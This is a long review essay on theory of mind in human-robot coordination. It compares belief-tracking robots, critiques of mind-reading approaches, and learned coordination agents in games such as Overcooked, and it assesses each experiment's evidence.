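Some evidence suggests that a single network could learn nesting. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, trained a small language model only on first-order questions about written Sally-Anne stories, then tested it on second-order ones. It got between 56% and 79% right, depending on how complicated the stories were, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three containers. This is weaker evidence if the first-order answer was often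 also the right second-order answer, since a model that ignored the nesting would then beat chance too. Arslan and colleagues designed their chocolate story to avoid this ambiguity.

Tavella and colleagues plan to compare their model with people in the same grid world, as Nguyen and Gonzalez did with a first-order model in 2022. This would show whether the model predicts agents as well as people do, but not whether people work better with a robot that uses it. No results from the project seem to have appeared by December 2026. Two of the co-authors, Samuele Vinanzi and Angelo Cangelosi, later worked on *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025), but the robot in that paper has a first-order model of what its user wants and believes. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) uses a similar task, with videos of two agents moving between rooms, to test existing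 multimodal models.

### A robot that keeps track of nested beliefs

Some systems had gone beyond first-order theory of mind before Tavella and colleagues wrote. *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* describes a humanoid robot that passes a second-order false-belief task, which Dissing and Bolander believed no robot had done before. Dynamic epistemic logic represents beliefs as sets of possible worlds and specifies how each event changes them.

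Say Ana, Ben and Cleo are in a room with a cube in box 1. The robot's model starts with one possible world, where the cube is in box 1, and everyone considers only that world possible. Ana leaves, and Ben moves the cube to box 2. The robot then makes two copies of the old world. It leaves one unchanged and puts the cube in box 2 in the other, which is now the real world. Ben and Cleo consider only the real world possible because they saw the move, while Ana, who didn't see it, considers only the unchanged world possible.

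A person believes something if it is true in every world she considers possible. To find out what Ben thinks Ana believes, the robot starts in the real world and moves to the world Ben considers possible, which is the real one again. From there it moves to the world Ana considers possible, where the cube is in box 1. So Ben believes that Ana believes the cube is in box 1:

$$B_{\text{Ben}}\,B_{\text{Ana}}\,\mathrm{In}(\text{cube}, \text{box 1})$$

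This way, the robot can answer questions of any depth by taking more steps, without separate rules for each depth. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024), a later paper from the pasta planner's group, adopts the same logic.

Dissing and Bolander's second-order task continues this story. Ben leaves too, and Cleo moves the cube back to box 1. Ana returns, finds the cube where it was when she left, moves it to box 2 and leaves again. Now Ana and Ben both correctly believe that the cube is in box 2, but each thinks the other believes it is in box 1. Dissing and Bolander designed the task on paper and then acted it out in front of the robot. The robot answered correctly, although they hadn't programmed it for this task.

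A robot with only first-order records would find nothing wrong here, because Ana and Ben are both right about the cube. Their mistakes about each other could still affect what they do. For example, Ana might tell Ben where the cube is, which he already knows, but she would waste little more than a sentence.

Dissing and Bolander tested the first-order version more thoroughly. Fifty people who were new to the robot played Sally and Anne, and the robot identified the false belief correctly in all 25 trials. In most trials, however, someone had to repeat an action because the cameras had missed it, usually because a cube had moved too fast. The robot's reasoning worked, but it could track people's beliefs reliably only if its cameras detected what they did.

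The robot also tracks only who is in the room and assumes everyone knows when somebody comes or goes, so it can't handle a person who secretly watches through a window, as Murat did in the chocolate story. It also assumes its own beliefs are always true, which rules out the hallway example.

When Dissing and Bolander had their robot use its model to help people, the robot needed only first-order theory of mind. If somebody says she has come for a certain cube, the robot checks whether she knows which box it is in and tells her if she doesn't. If she reaches for a box that she wrongly thinks still contains a particular cube, the robot alerts her.

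Some systems can answer questions about other agents' beliefs but fail to use that knowledge when they act. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) put language models in charge of several agents in a simulated house. The agents had private information and could send only a few messages. On a set of hard tasks, Gemini-Pro, Gemini-Flash, GPT-5.4 and o3 each succeeded in 3% to 7% of attempts, but correctly answered 42% to 64% of questions about what other agents knew.

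The gap is less general than this suggests. On the standard tasks, both Gemini models completed a larger share of tasks than they answered questions correctly. Gemini-Flash, for example, completed 42.5% of the tasks and answered 27.5% of the questions correctly. Juneja and colleagues also generated the hard tasks mostly from examples that earlier models had failed, and stronger models have come out since.

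### Inferring what a person expects of the robot

Dissing and Bolander's robot works out what people believe from what they could see. This doesn't help if someone already has the wrong idea of the robot when they arrive. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, tried to infer people's ideas of a robot from how they moved around it.

In their example, people walk past a robot arm that is putting objects into a box. Someone who expects the arm to stay near the box will pass close by, while someone who thinks it might swing out will keep her distance. The robot can use the same calculation as in the tea example, replacing the person's goal with her expectation of the robot.

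Suppose people keep their distance from a robot's arm 70% of the time if they expect it to swing out, and 20% of the time if they don't. If both expectations were equally likely beforehand, seeing a person keep her distance raises the probability that she expects a swing from 0.5 to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2), or about 0.78. But she might also keep her distance because she is carrying hot coffee, and the robot will misjudge what she expects if its model leaves that out.

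Brooks and Szafir tested the method online with 102 people, who moved a character across a grid past a virtual robot. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed spot or chased them. Participants first read how the robot would move and had to answer a question about it correctly, so Brooks and Szafir knew what each participant expected the robot to do.

They set the model's parameters with data from 10 participants and tested it on the other 92. It identified the correct expectation out of four 45.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of its mistakes came from confusing the two robots that people could safely pass up close (the stationary one and the one with a fixed goal) with each other, or confusing the two that they couldn't. So the model mainly detected whether people thought it was safe to get close, which may be the most useful information for a robot.

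The model didn't clearly improve predictions of where people were going. A simpler version, which assumed people saw the robot as a stationary obstacle, was slightly better early in each trial and slightly worse later. The study also couldn't show whether the method detects mistaken expectations, because everybody's expectations were correct.

This may not count as second-order ToM. Brooks and Szafir's model represents the person's expectation only as a rule for how the robot will move, and that rule doesn't attribute any beliefs to the robot. Someone can likewise expect a gate to swing out, and predicting how she will walk around it takes only first-order ToM.

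### Planning with a partner who has a different plan in mind

In *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs*, Zhang and Williams (2023) model a robot's beliefs about what its partner thinks the team can do. In their example, a robot fetches a mug or a glass, and a person makes coffee or gets orange juice. Coffee has to go in the mug and juice in the glass, but the person thinks any combination will work. The robot can wait for her to choose a drink and then fetch the right container. If it has to go first, it can explain the rule or announce that it wants coffee.

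In this system, each possible world contains a list of constraints on the plan, and each agent ranks the worlds by how plausible it finds them. The world the person finds most plausible lacks the rule about containers. If the robot explains the rule and she trusts it, she drops that world and moves to one that includes the rule. The ranking can therefore represent people changing their minds when they hear something new, which Dissing and Bolander's version of the logic can't.

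The planner looks up to three physical actions ahead and simulates what each agent would do given its own beliefs. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0. To penalise talking, the planner multiplies the score by 0.9 for each explanation or question and by 0.85 for each announcement of intent. If the robot has to go first and takes the mug without speaking, the person sees no reason to prefer coffee and picks juice half the time, so silence scores 0.5. Explaining the rule scores 0.9, so the robot should speak. If she can choose first, waiting scores 1, so the robot should keep quiet.

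None of this requires second-order ToM, since the robot only has to model her as unaware of the rule. The planner also avoids any action that would surprise the partner, and here second-order ToM does matter. Anyone who sees the robot pick up the mug learns that it thinks a plan with the mug can work. If she thought the robot had ruled the mug out, the action would surprise her, so the robot explains itself before picking it up.

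Zhang and Williams tested the planner with pairs of software agents on tasks such as making breakfast, solving word puzzles, and search and rescue. Given enough computing time, it succeeded more often than a planner that assumed everyone shared its beliefs, and it made fewer fatal mistakes. Sometimes neither agent acted and the task stalled. No people took part. The simpler planner had no model of its partner's beliefs, so the improvement could have come entirely from first-order ToM.

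### Do the examples need second-order ToM?

Most of the examples that Tavella and colleagues give don't need second-order reasoning as described. To predict which aisle another robot will take, a warehouse robot needs a model of that robot's goal, which is first-order. It could also ask by radio. Second-order reasoning becomes more useful if the radio fails and two robots meet at a junction, because each then has to guess what the other expects it to do. *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) reports that first-order reasoning can work well for teams of robots with no human partners, but that higher-order reasoning is more robust without communication and with unreliable sensors.

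The care robot has to track what several people believe, but tracking each person's beliefs separately is still first-order modelling. Suppose a woman wrongly thinks her evening tablet is now due in the morning. Her son assumes she knows when to take it, so he doesn't remind her. A first-order robot can detect her mistake and tell her. It needs second-order modelling, of what the son thinks his mother believes, only if it has to predict whether he will remind her, perhaps because the family would rather he did it.

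Tavella and colleagues also suggest that second-order ToM would let a robot predict what one person will do after someone else tells them something. But if Ben tells Ana that the shop is closed, the robot can just record that Ana now believes it is closed. The robot needs a second-order model if Ana might not believe Ben, for instance because she thinks he is relying on last year's opening hours.

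In the trust example, the second robot could send its trust estimate to the first. Modelling that estimate is second-order if it measures whether the person means well, because it is then a belief about her intentions. If it measures how often her information turns out to be correct, the first robot needs only a first-order model of the second.

The hallway example involves a belief about what the robot knows, but a designer could anticipate this and have the robot say "I can't see the step" whenever something blocks its view. Similarly, a designer who knows that people misread an arm's direct path can often make the movement legible by programming a more obvious path. In both cases the designer reasons about what the partner will think, so the robot doesn't have to do it while it works.

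Fixed rules like these work less well when partners differ. Ben relies on the robot's warnings, but a visitor who has never met the robot doesn't, and would find constant reports about what it can't see annoying. The robot could adjust using only a record of their habits, which would show that Ben no longer looks down and the visitor does. To adjust correctly on the first day, before either had any habits to observe, it would need a model of what each of them thinks the robot can see.

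## The case against building coordination on mind-reading

On the first day, the hallway robot can also find out how far Ben relies on it by slowing down near the step, seeing whether he looks at the floor, and speaking up if he doesn't. It would learn from his response, without first working out what he thinks it can see. Some critics of theory of mind (ToM) in robotics think that most coordination works this way and that designers should start from this kind of interaction.

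### Three assumptions about how people understand each other

Jung begins with two people passing in a hallway. One raises a hand and moves it from side to side. On the usual account, the other sees the movement, infers an intention to greet, and decides to wave back. Jung thinks this account rests on three assumptions.

The "inside-out" assumption is that behaviour gets its meaning from hidden mental states, so an observer has to infer those states from the behaviour. Jung objects that people often act as they do because the situation calls for it. Someone who receives a favour says "thank you" because that is the expected response, whether or not she feels grateful. A robot that can predict plausible next actions may not need a model of gratitude.

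Under the "mentalizing" assumption, people can understand each other only through inference. Jung argues that they also do so by taking part in the interaction. In conversation, each reply shows how the person replying understood the previous remark, which gives the other person a chance to correct a misunderstanding. If Ana says "there's coffee in the kitchen" and Ben answers "no thanks", she can tell that he heard an offer and explain that she was asking him to bring her some. Neither of them had to work out the other's thoughts in advance.

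The "sufficiency" assumption is that behaviour and its context already contain the meaning, so a passive observer with enough data could extract it. The Sally-Anne task relies on this assumption, since the child watches the story without taking part. For Jung, a raised hand is only a potential greeting until somebody responds to it as one.

These objections come from two research traditions. Ethnomethodology and conversation analysis, which Harold Garfinkel and Harvey Sacks helped to found, study the practical methods people use to make their actions intelligible to each other. According to participatory sense-making, a theory by Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo, understanding arises from the interaction itself, which can develop in ways neither person intends. For example, two people trying to pass each other in a corridor may keep stepping to the same side.

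Jung wants robots to learn policies for entering, sustaining and repairing interaction. Designers would train them to respond promptly, notice whether a person is reacting to them, and recover when something unexpected happens. Each action would also test how the person responds. A robot carrying the table with Ben could pull gently towards the study and, if he resisted, stop and ask. It would discover the disagreement without representing his belief that the table is going to the kitchen.

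Jung credits ToM with major advances but predicts that its assumptions will lead to a plateau in the range of social situations robots can handle. Jung gives no measure or date for this plateau, and supports the prediction with arguments and examples rather than an experiment. One example is a 2016 project by Sadigh and colleagues, in which an autonomous car influences other drivers through its own movements. The project is a good example of learning by taking part, but the car still relies on a model of the other person. It predicts each driver's response by assuming that the driver is maximising a reward function, which is close to inferring a goal.

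Defenders of ToM can also accept much of what Jung says about probing. A robot that assigns probabilities to Ana's goals can choose an action in order to learn from her response which goal she has. None of the architectures that Bianco and Ognibene checked did this, so Jung's complaint applies more to the robots people have built than to the approach itself.

A harder problem for Jung is that people can repair a misunderstanding only once it shows. Suppose Ana leaves the house while the oven is on. She may want it on because she is cooking a stew, or Ben may have turned it on without her knowing while she was upstairs. She looks the same at the front door in both cases, so a robot that reacts only to the current scene has to warn her in both or in neither. Warning her in both is fine if this happens once a month, but not several times a day. With a record of what she has seen, the robot could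 warn her only when she doesn't know the oven is on.

### Scripts by default

In *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025) object to how researchers build ToM into AI, though they think ToM can be very useful. They describe four misconceptions and say they have had trouble with the literature themselves.

Van der Meulen and colleagues dispute the argument that AI systems should have a theory-of-mind (ToM) module because people have one. A hospital robot might have to find out what a patient wants, notice that he is moving towards something, and judge whether he is lying about his medicine. Van der Meulen and colleagues argue that these are different skills, and cite a review of 40 brain studies in which ToM tasks drew on many regions. This is a good reason to doubt that one component can cover everything called ToM, but a weaker reason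 to avoid a component for one job, such as tracking who saw an object move, because a robot's software needn't be organised like a brain. They accept specific implementations of this kind.

Van der Meulen and colleagues reject the misconception that matters most for coordination, that every social interaction requires advanced ToM. In their example, a colleague in a hot office asks you to open the window, and you get up without thinking. You start to wonder why they asked only when you notice that they are sitting closer to the window than you are. People mostly follow scripts and start reasoning about minds when something doesn't fit the script, so the paper recommends that AI systems do the same.

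Critics cite a statistical model, trained on records of people playing the negotiation game Coloured Trails, that did about as well as a model with explicit theory of mind. The chess program Maia, also trained on human games, predicts about half of people's moves in positions with several sensible options. But chess is an easy case for the critics, since both players can see the whole board and neither can have a false belief about where a piece is. Van der Meulen and colleagues found that software agents in a cooperative counting task needed a model of their partner to settle on a strategy, but could then stop using it as long as the partner and the rules stayed the same. This suggests that partner models are most useful with new partners and after the rules change.

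Some systems that track beliefs already work roughly this way. Hiatt and colleagues' robot simulates its teammate only after she does something unexpected. The weakness is that something has to trigger the reasoning. Ana walking out of the front door is normal, so a robot that follows scripts by default wouldn't try to work out what she knows about the oven.

The other two misconceptions are that all ToM is the same and that current AI systems already have it. People more easily understand those who resemble them, and a machine with different senses and no bodily needs shares much less with its human partner than another person would. Van der Meulen and colleagues therefore advise designers not to make a system seem more human than it is. They also want tests in real social settings, partly because the language models of the time did worse when they had to take a character's perspective in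 a dialogue than when they read the same situation as a story.

### Whose mind does the robot model?

In *Theory of Whose Mind?*, a paper from the main 2026 conference on human-robot interaction, Elmadagli and Renoux argue that the field should abandon the concept of theory of mind. They criticise its scientific basis and its treatment of some people as abnormal.

Much of the research on theory of mind grew out of the claim that autistic people lack it. Elmadagli and Renoux consider this circular, because researchers defined the ability partly by its supposed absence in autistic children. They also cite evidence against the claim. Many autistic people pass false-belief tasks, and when autistic people's scores improve, their parents and teachers don't rate them as better adjusted socially. The tests also depend heavily on language. Deaf children whose deaf parents sign pass them at the typical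 age, while deaf children in hearing families without fluent signers pass them later.

The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, proposed the "double empathy problem" as an alternative. On this view, autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other, rather than one side having a deficit. Later research found that non-autistic people struggle to read autistic people's mental states.

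Robot designers risk building a model that works for one group of people but is wrong about another. A robot that treats eye contact as a sign of attention could decide that a man who listens best while looking away isn't listening, and repeat everything to him. The robot would make this mistake because it was using the wrong evidence, even though his beliefs would be easy enough to model.

Replacing the belief model with a learned policy doesn't remove this risk, because the policy also depends on whose behaviour it was trained on. Elmadagli and Renoux's objection is therefore a reason to test any collaborative robot with a wide range of people.

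They also "fully agree" that robots need to manage false beliefs and take other people's perspectives to collaborate. They would keep research such as Devin and Alami's, in which a robot tells its partner what she needs to know for a shared plan, but stop calling it ToM. They object much more to the name, and to one view of what a normal mind is like, than to tracking what a partner has seen.

### Learning from a model of human behaviour

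A more direct challenge to mental-state models is to train a system to coordinate without one. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) did this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two players share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it. They must divide the work and keep out of each other's way.

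Game-playing agents are often trained by self-play, in which they practise with copies of themselves. This works well in competitive games, where an opponent's mistake helps the agent. In the competitive version of a small example from Carroll and colleagues, the agent expects a payoff of 3 and gets 7 when the human blunders. In the cooperative version, it expects 8 and gets 1, because its plan relied on the human choosing well.

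Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people for each of five kitchen layouts. They used these to train a model that imitates human play, then trained an agent to work with that model. Each of sixty people then played with either this agent, one trained by self-play, or one trained with a population of other agents. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than either of the others. It did better in three layouts, and in the remaining two it did about as well as the better of the other agents.

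In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top pot. It would stand waiting for the human to deliver soup from that pot while the human was filling the bottom one. The agent trained with the human model had learned to use both pots.

This supports modelling how people behave, but is little evidence on whether to model what they believe. The human model uses the current state of the game, such as where the players are and what is in each pot, to assign a probability to each possible move. It doesn't track what a player has seen or wants, so it gives the same probabilities for two players in the same position even if they have different plans. Both players can also see the whole kitchen, so neither has a false belief about the soup, and a belief tracker would have had almost nothing to track. Carroll and colleagues asked whether a human model is useful at all, and they suggest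 ToM as one way to make such a model work better in unfamiliar situations.

In experiments, a planning agent did well with a simulated human when it had an exact model of that human, but a slightly wrong model could leave it stuck in a loop. Models of a person's beliefs carry the same risk.

Even the benefit of modelling human behaviour is uncertain. The imitation model played more erratically than a self-play agent, so its partner may have improved because it practised in more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because training with a population of agents should have had a similar effect and didn't. But in *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) also trained agents on situations that an unfamiliar partner might create. They concluded that most coordination failures in the original game came from agents meeting situations they hadn't practised,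 which makes it more plausible that varied practice explains the improvement.

### Learning from varied partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, did without a human model. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved each one at three stages (untrained, half-trained and fully trained). They then trained a new agent to play well with all 96 partners. They call this method Fictitious Co-Play. The separately trained agents had different habits, such as which way they walked round a counter, and the earlier versions stood in for less skilled players.

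In their experiment, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a model of human play. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner, though only narrowly over the one trained with the human model. When it was trained without less skilled partners, its average deliveries with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7, and its teams with real people also did much worse.

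This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, since it comes from real people doing a shared task with an objective outcome. The comparison with the human model is a little unfair, because Strouse and colleagues trained that model on about a third as much human data as Carroll and colleagues had used. They also tested only one game, in which players could see the whole kitchen and knew the goal from the start.

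Training with varied partners is not always enough. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports results from OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues' harder version of the game, where some kitchens require partners to agree on a convention as they play. When separately trained Fictitious Co-Play agents played together, they averaged between 1 and 46 points across six kitchens. Policies that Claude Fable 5.1 had written as computer programs averaged between 130 and 218. Language models had improved such programs using only games in which the programs played against themselves, yet some of the programs model how a partner will respond. None of these tests involved people, but they show that a system can develop a partner model without being asked to.

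Defenders of ToM can similarly point out that the agent that did well with people had a memory, so it could have kept track of what each partner was like. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, tested whether this happens. They trained agents with memory to play Overcooked with partners that differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. The agents could tell their partner which job to do, but they were not trained to predict the partner's behaviour.

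Mon-Williams and colleagues then checked whether a simple classifier could read the partner's speed from an agent's memory. At the start of a game, the classifier did no better than one trained on random data, but it improved as the agent saw more of its partner. It was much less accurate for agents that couldn't assign jobs and so had less use for the information. Agents with memory also did better than agents without it, including with partners they had never met.

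So a system with no partner-modelling component can still learn about its partner. However, the partners were programs, and the system learned how fast they worked, which is an ability rather than a belief or a goal. The result makes it plausible that a learned system could also learn to represent beliefs if they mattered to its tasks, but it doesn't show that one has.

### Robots that learn to help from demonstrations

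Vision-language-action models apply the learned approach to physical robots. They are large neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and output the robot's movements. In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one on several assembly tasks, with 100 demonstrations of each. In one task, a person builds a small chair while the robot hands over screwdrivers and bolts. The robot has to detect whether she is starting on the seat or the back, because the two parts need different tools.

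The robot had no separate component for working out what the person intended, but Xu and colleagues describe its policy as if it averaged over her possible intentions:

$$\pi(a \mid o, l) = \int \pi(a \mid o, l, z)\, p(z \mid o, l)\, dz$$

$a$ is the robot's action, $o$ is what it currently observes, $l$ is the instruction and $z$ is the person's intention. The equation describes what a good policy should do, but it doesn't show that the network calculates $p(z \mid o, l)$ anywhere.

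The robot sometimes handed over a tool before the person was ready. It predicted its movements in chunks of 16 steps, which cover 1.6 seconds of a demonstration. A chunk from the end of a waiting period could include the start of the handover, so the model learned to begin handing over too early. Xu and colleagues corrected this by steering the robot towards positions where it had waited in the demonstrations. When a person sat still for five minutes, a robot that carried out whole chunks made an average of 2.8 premature handovers, but with the correction it made none.

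Sixteen people then assembled a radio with each of two versions of the robot. One version carried out 4 steps before predicting again, and the other carried out 12 and used the correction. Everyone finished the assembly with both. The 12-step version was faster and needed fewer resets, and 11 people preferred it, but it made more small mistakes. It also bumped people's hands more often, an average of 0.5 times per session compared with 0.06. Most of these collisions happened when people held out their hands higher than the demonstrators had, or near the edge of the camera's view. Both versions got below-average usability scores.

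The study shows that a robot can learn to assist people through a long task without an explicit model of their minds. It can't show that this works better than using such a model, because both versions used the same learned approach. The robot also isn't quite what Jung has in mind, since it still infers a person's intention from images. A robot with a policy for repair might instead start to offer the screwdriver, see that nobody was reaching for it, and draw back.

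Reacting works best when a single observation is enough to tell what the person needs, as it was in these tasks. Xu and colleagues leave memory to future work. In the oven example, the current image is the same whether or not Ana knows that the oven is on, so $p(z \mid o, l)$ must be the same too. A robot with memory could distinguish the two cases, but it would have to learn from its training that what people have seen affects what they do. A belief tracker has that rule built in and can apply it to an oven, a window or anything else on its list of facts.

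### What would separate the two views

Team scores on familiar tasks won't settle the disagreement. Van der Meulen and colleagues point out that someone may open a door for a coworker after thinking about what the coworker wants, or out of habit, and an observer couldn't tell which. Likewise, a robot that relies on learned behaviour and one that tracks people's beliefs could score equally well for different reasons.

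A better test would compare two robots with the same learned policy, including memory and training in repairing misunderstandings, but give only one a belief tracker. Each would work with real people on a task where things sometimes change while the person is out of the room, including in ways the robots weren't trained on. When the person returns, the scene should look the same whether or not they know about the change.

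If the robot with the tracker prevented more serious mistakes without interrupting more often, that would be good evidence for modelling beliefs explicitly. If the two robots did equally well, researchers could search the learned robot's memory for a record of what the person had seen, then alter that record. If the robot's behaviour changed as a result, it would be tracking beliefs, though it would remain unclear whether designers need to build this in. If researchers found no such record and the robot still coped with new kinds of hidden change, Jung's position would be much stronger.

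## What experiments with robots have found

In 2025, Angelopoulos and colleagues compared four versions of a virtual robot, which took account of a person's beliefs, desires, both or neither. They paired each participant with one version in a room where something changed out of sight.

### A robot that notices the toys have moved

In one task, a person and a robot tidy away a ball and a teddy bear. Suppose the bear is on the left and the ball is on the right when the person, Ana, first looks. Fog then hides the room, and the toys swap places without her knowing. The robot asks whether it should pick up the object on the left or the right. Ana wants the ball, so she says right, where the bear now is.

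A robot that considered only her answer and the actual room would conclude that she wanted the bear. The full version avoids this mistake by inferring her belief and her desire together. It stores how probable Ana thinks each arrangement of the toys is, and updates these probabilities as it moves around. In slightly simplified form, the update is

$$b_t(w_t) \propto P(o_t \mid w_t, p_t)\,P(w_t, p_t \mid w_{t-1}, p_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\,b_{t-1}(w_{t-1})$$

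Here $b$ is Ana's belief, $w$ is an arrangement of the toys, $p$ is the robot's position, $a$ is its last action and $o$ is what Ana observes. In the model, Ana keeps her earlier belief until she observes something that conflicts with it. She can't see the swap through the fog, so in the model she still thinks the ball is on the right, and her answer counts as a request for the ball.

The robot learned what to do by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. Angelopoulos and colleagues divided the job into subtasks, which were to collect and deliver each toy. The value of an action $a$ in situation $s$ during subtask $i$ then has two parts:

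$$Q(i,s,a) = V(i,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

$V$ is the expected reward from the current subtask, and $C$ is the expected reward from the rest of the job. Ana's desire is represented as a bonus for moving towards the toy she prefers. On a ten-by-ten grid, each step towards that toy earns 0.05 and each step away loses 0.05, if later rewards count as much as immediate ones. The robot trained for 10,000 episodes, and the toys changed places in half of them.

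The four versions behaved as follows:

- With beliefs and desires, the robot went where the participant sent it, said that somebody seemed to have moved the toys, and asked whether to take this one or go to the other location.
- With beliefs only, it said that the toys had changed places, then picked up whichever one it had found.
- With desires only, it went where the participant sent it, said it was picking up the object she had suggested, and took the wrong toy.
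- With neither, it went to the location she hadn't chosen and said it was picking up the object.

The study's 110 participants, all online, rated how well they understood the robot, how well they could predict it and how closely its behaviour matched their expectations. Angelopoulos and colleagues combined these ratings into a transparency score. Both versions of the robot that considered beliefs scored significantly higher than both versions that didn't. They also got higher ratings for helping people understand what had changed in the room, which is the study's evidence that the robot can correct false beliefs.

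Modelling desires as well as beliefs made no significant difference to either result, and the robot that modelled only desires did no better than the one that modelled neither. Most of the measurable benefit therefore seems to have come from the robot's remark that the toys had moved. However, with about 27 people per version, the study could easily have missed a smaller benefit from modelling desires.

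The robot didn't need a model of anyone's beliefs to make that remark. Its explanations were scripted, and every participant had missed the swap, so a robot that always announced what it found would have been right every time. As in the oven example, a robot with a belief model would have done better only if some participants had already known about the change.

The study also doesn't show that anyone worked better with the robot. Participants chose left or right, and those with the full version answered its follow-up question, but otherwise they only watched. All the outcomes were ratings. Asking participants where the toys were at the end would have tested directly whether they still had a false belief, but the questionnaire didn't include that question.

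### When people reject the correction

The group had used a similar model in an earlier study. *Bayesian Theory of Mind for False Belief Understanding in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2023) describes a man who puts a ball in one of two boxes. Someone else moves the ball to the other box, and the man then goes to the first one. If he was out of the room during the move, he is probably looking for the ball, and the robot should point to the other box. If he saw the move, he is probably not interested in the ball. He goes to the same box in both cases, so to respond correctly, the robot must keep track of what he has seen.

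Hellou and colleagues tested the model on 500 simulated sequences, each with eight visits to the boxes. Its estimate of how often the man had a false belief closely followed the true rate. It was worse at inferring what he wanted when he wasn't near a box. These tests compared overall rates, and a model can get a rate right while being wrong about individual visits. The humanoid robot Pepper gave the right response when two people acted out both cases, which shows that the system can run on a real robot. The study didn't measure whether the system helps people.

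Two years later, the group tested belief correction on people who could refuse it. In *Can You Handle The Truth?* (Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025), 98 people worked with Pepper in person. Each participant drew a slip of paper with a sequence of three colours, and Pepper had to work out the sequence from the order in which they asked for three coloured balls. Participants saw which box each ball was in, then left the room to fill in a questionnaire while the experimenter swapped two of the balls.

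The robot Pepper corrected 50 of the participants when they were mistaken about where a ball was, and went along with the mistake for the other 48. Pepper's corrections were right, but only 8 of the 50 people accepted them. The final sequence was wrong if the person dismissed the correction or Pepper went along with the mistake, so the belief model could have helped at most 8 of the 50 human-robot pairs to succeed.

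The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they trusted Pepper, how warm and competent they found it, or even whether they felt it had taken their initial belief into account.

Some participants said the correction made them suspicious, and others trusted the experimenter more than the robot. Such doubt is reasonable. Suppose Ana is 95% sure that the green ball is where she last saw it, and thinks Pepper is right about such things 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, she should still be 83% sure after Pepper contradicts her. If Pepper explained that it had seen the experimenter move the ball, she might think it 98% reliable on this point, and should then be only 28% sure.

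Hellou and colleagues suggest trying an explanation like this, following a participant's comment. Pepper would need second-order ToM to work out for itself that Ana needs an explanation, but a designer could instead program it to give its reasons whenever it corrects someone.

### Hints in a memory game

In *Enhancing Robot Assistive Behaviour with Reinforcement Learning and Theory of Mind*, Andriella, Falcone and Rossi (2024) measured both how well people performed and what they thought of the robot. At a technology fair, 56 people played a memory game with help from a Furhat, a tabletop robot with an animated face. Players turned over 24 face-down cards, two at a time, to find matching pairs.

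Each participant played with one of two versions of the robot. Both used the same learned policy to decide whether to give no help or to tell the player a card's row, column or exact location. The version with ToM also tracked which cards the player had turned over. If she had turned over a shark several times, for example, this version inferred that she was looking for the other shark. It then gave her a hint about the pair and explained why it had chosen that hint.

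Players with this version finished in 55 moves and 159 seconds on average, compared with 58 moves and 187 seconds for the others. They followed 92% of its hints, while the others followed 86% of theirs. They also got less help, probably because the policy gave more help after mistakes and they made fewer.

The study's main weakness is the version of the robot used for comparison. Before a player turned over her first card, it gave random hints without explaining them. The ToM version may have done better because its hints were useful or because it explained them, which Andriella and colleagues partly acknowledge. A fairer comparison would be a robot that gave equally detailed explanations and pointed to useful cards, but didn't try to infer which card the player was looking for.

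The statistical evidence is also weak. The reported difference in moves ($t = 1.71$) is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test, and the difference in time would be borderline in a two-sided test. Andriella and colleagues tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, and they call their findings "indicative rather than conclusive". The abstract of the journal version of *Enhancing Robot Assistive Behaviour with Reinforcement Learning and Theory of Mind* describes the robot as "simulating" ToM.

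In a 2022 study by Shvo and colleagues, a planner reasoned about people's beliefs and inferred their intentions so that a Pepper robot could help without being asked. According to Andriella and colleagues, people found this robot more useful and more socially competent than one without theory of mind. These opinions don't show whether the robot's help improved the work.

A sushi-making experiment by Buehler and colleagues came closer to measuring coordination. The robot took into account what the person believed and guided her to the correct ingredient if she was mistaken. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, people who got this help recovered much earlier from not knowing something than people who got no information. However, a hidden human operator controlled the robot. The experiment also compared this help only with giving no information, so a robot that read out every step of the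 recipe might have helped just as much.

### Partners who each see half of the goal

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) compared a physical robot with and without a ToM module. A person and a robot arm build a structure from nine coloured pieces in a space four cells wide, deep and high. Each sees only their own picture of how the finished structure should look from their side, and the structure has to match both pictures.

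The robot starts with four pictures that the person might have and gives each a probability of 25%. For each picture, a language model predicts what she would do if she had it, then compares the prediction with what she has done. The robot raises the probability of the pictures whose predictions fit best. This is inverse planning, as in the tea example, but the language model's predictions replace the Boltzmann formula, so the robot doesn't have to solve a separate planning problem for every picture.

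Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot in a random order. They all finished the structure both with and without the theory-of-mind module, taking an average of 5.2 steps with it and 6.4 without it. Their average trust rating was 68.6 before the experiment, 84.9 after working with the module and 81.1 after working without it.

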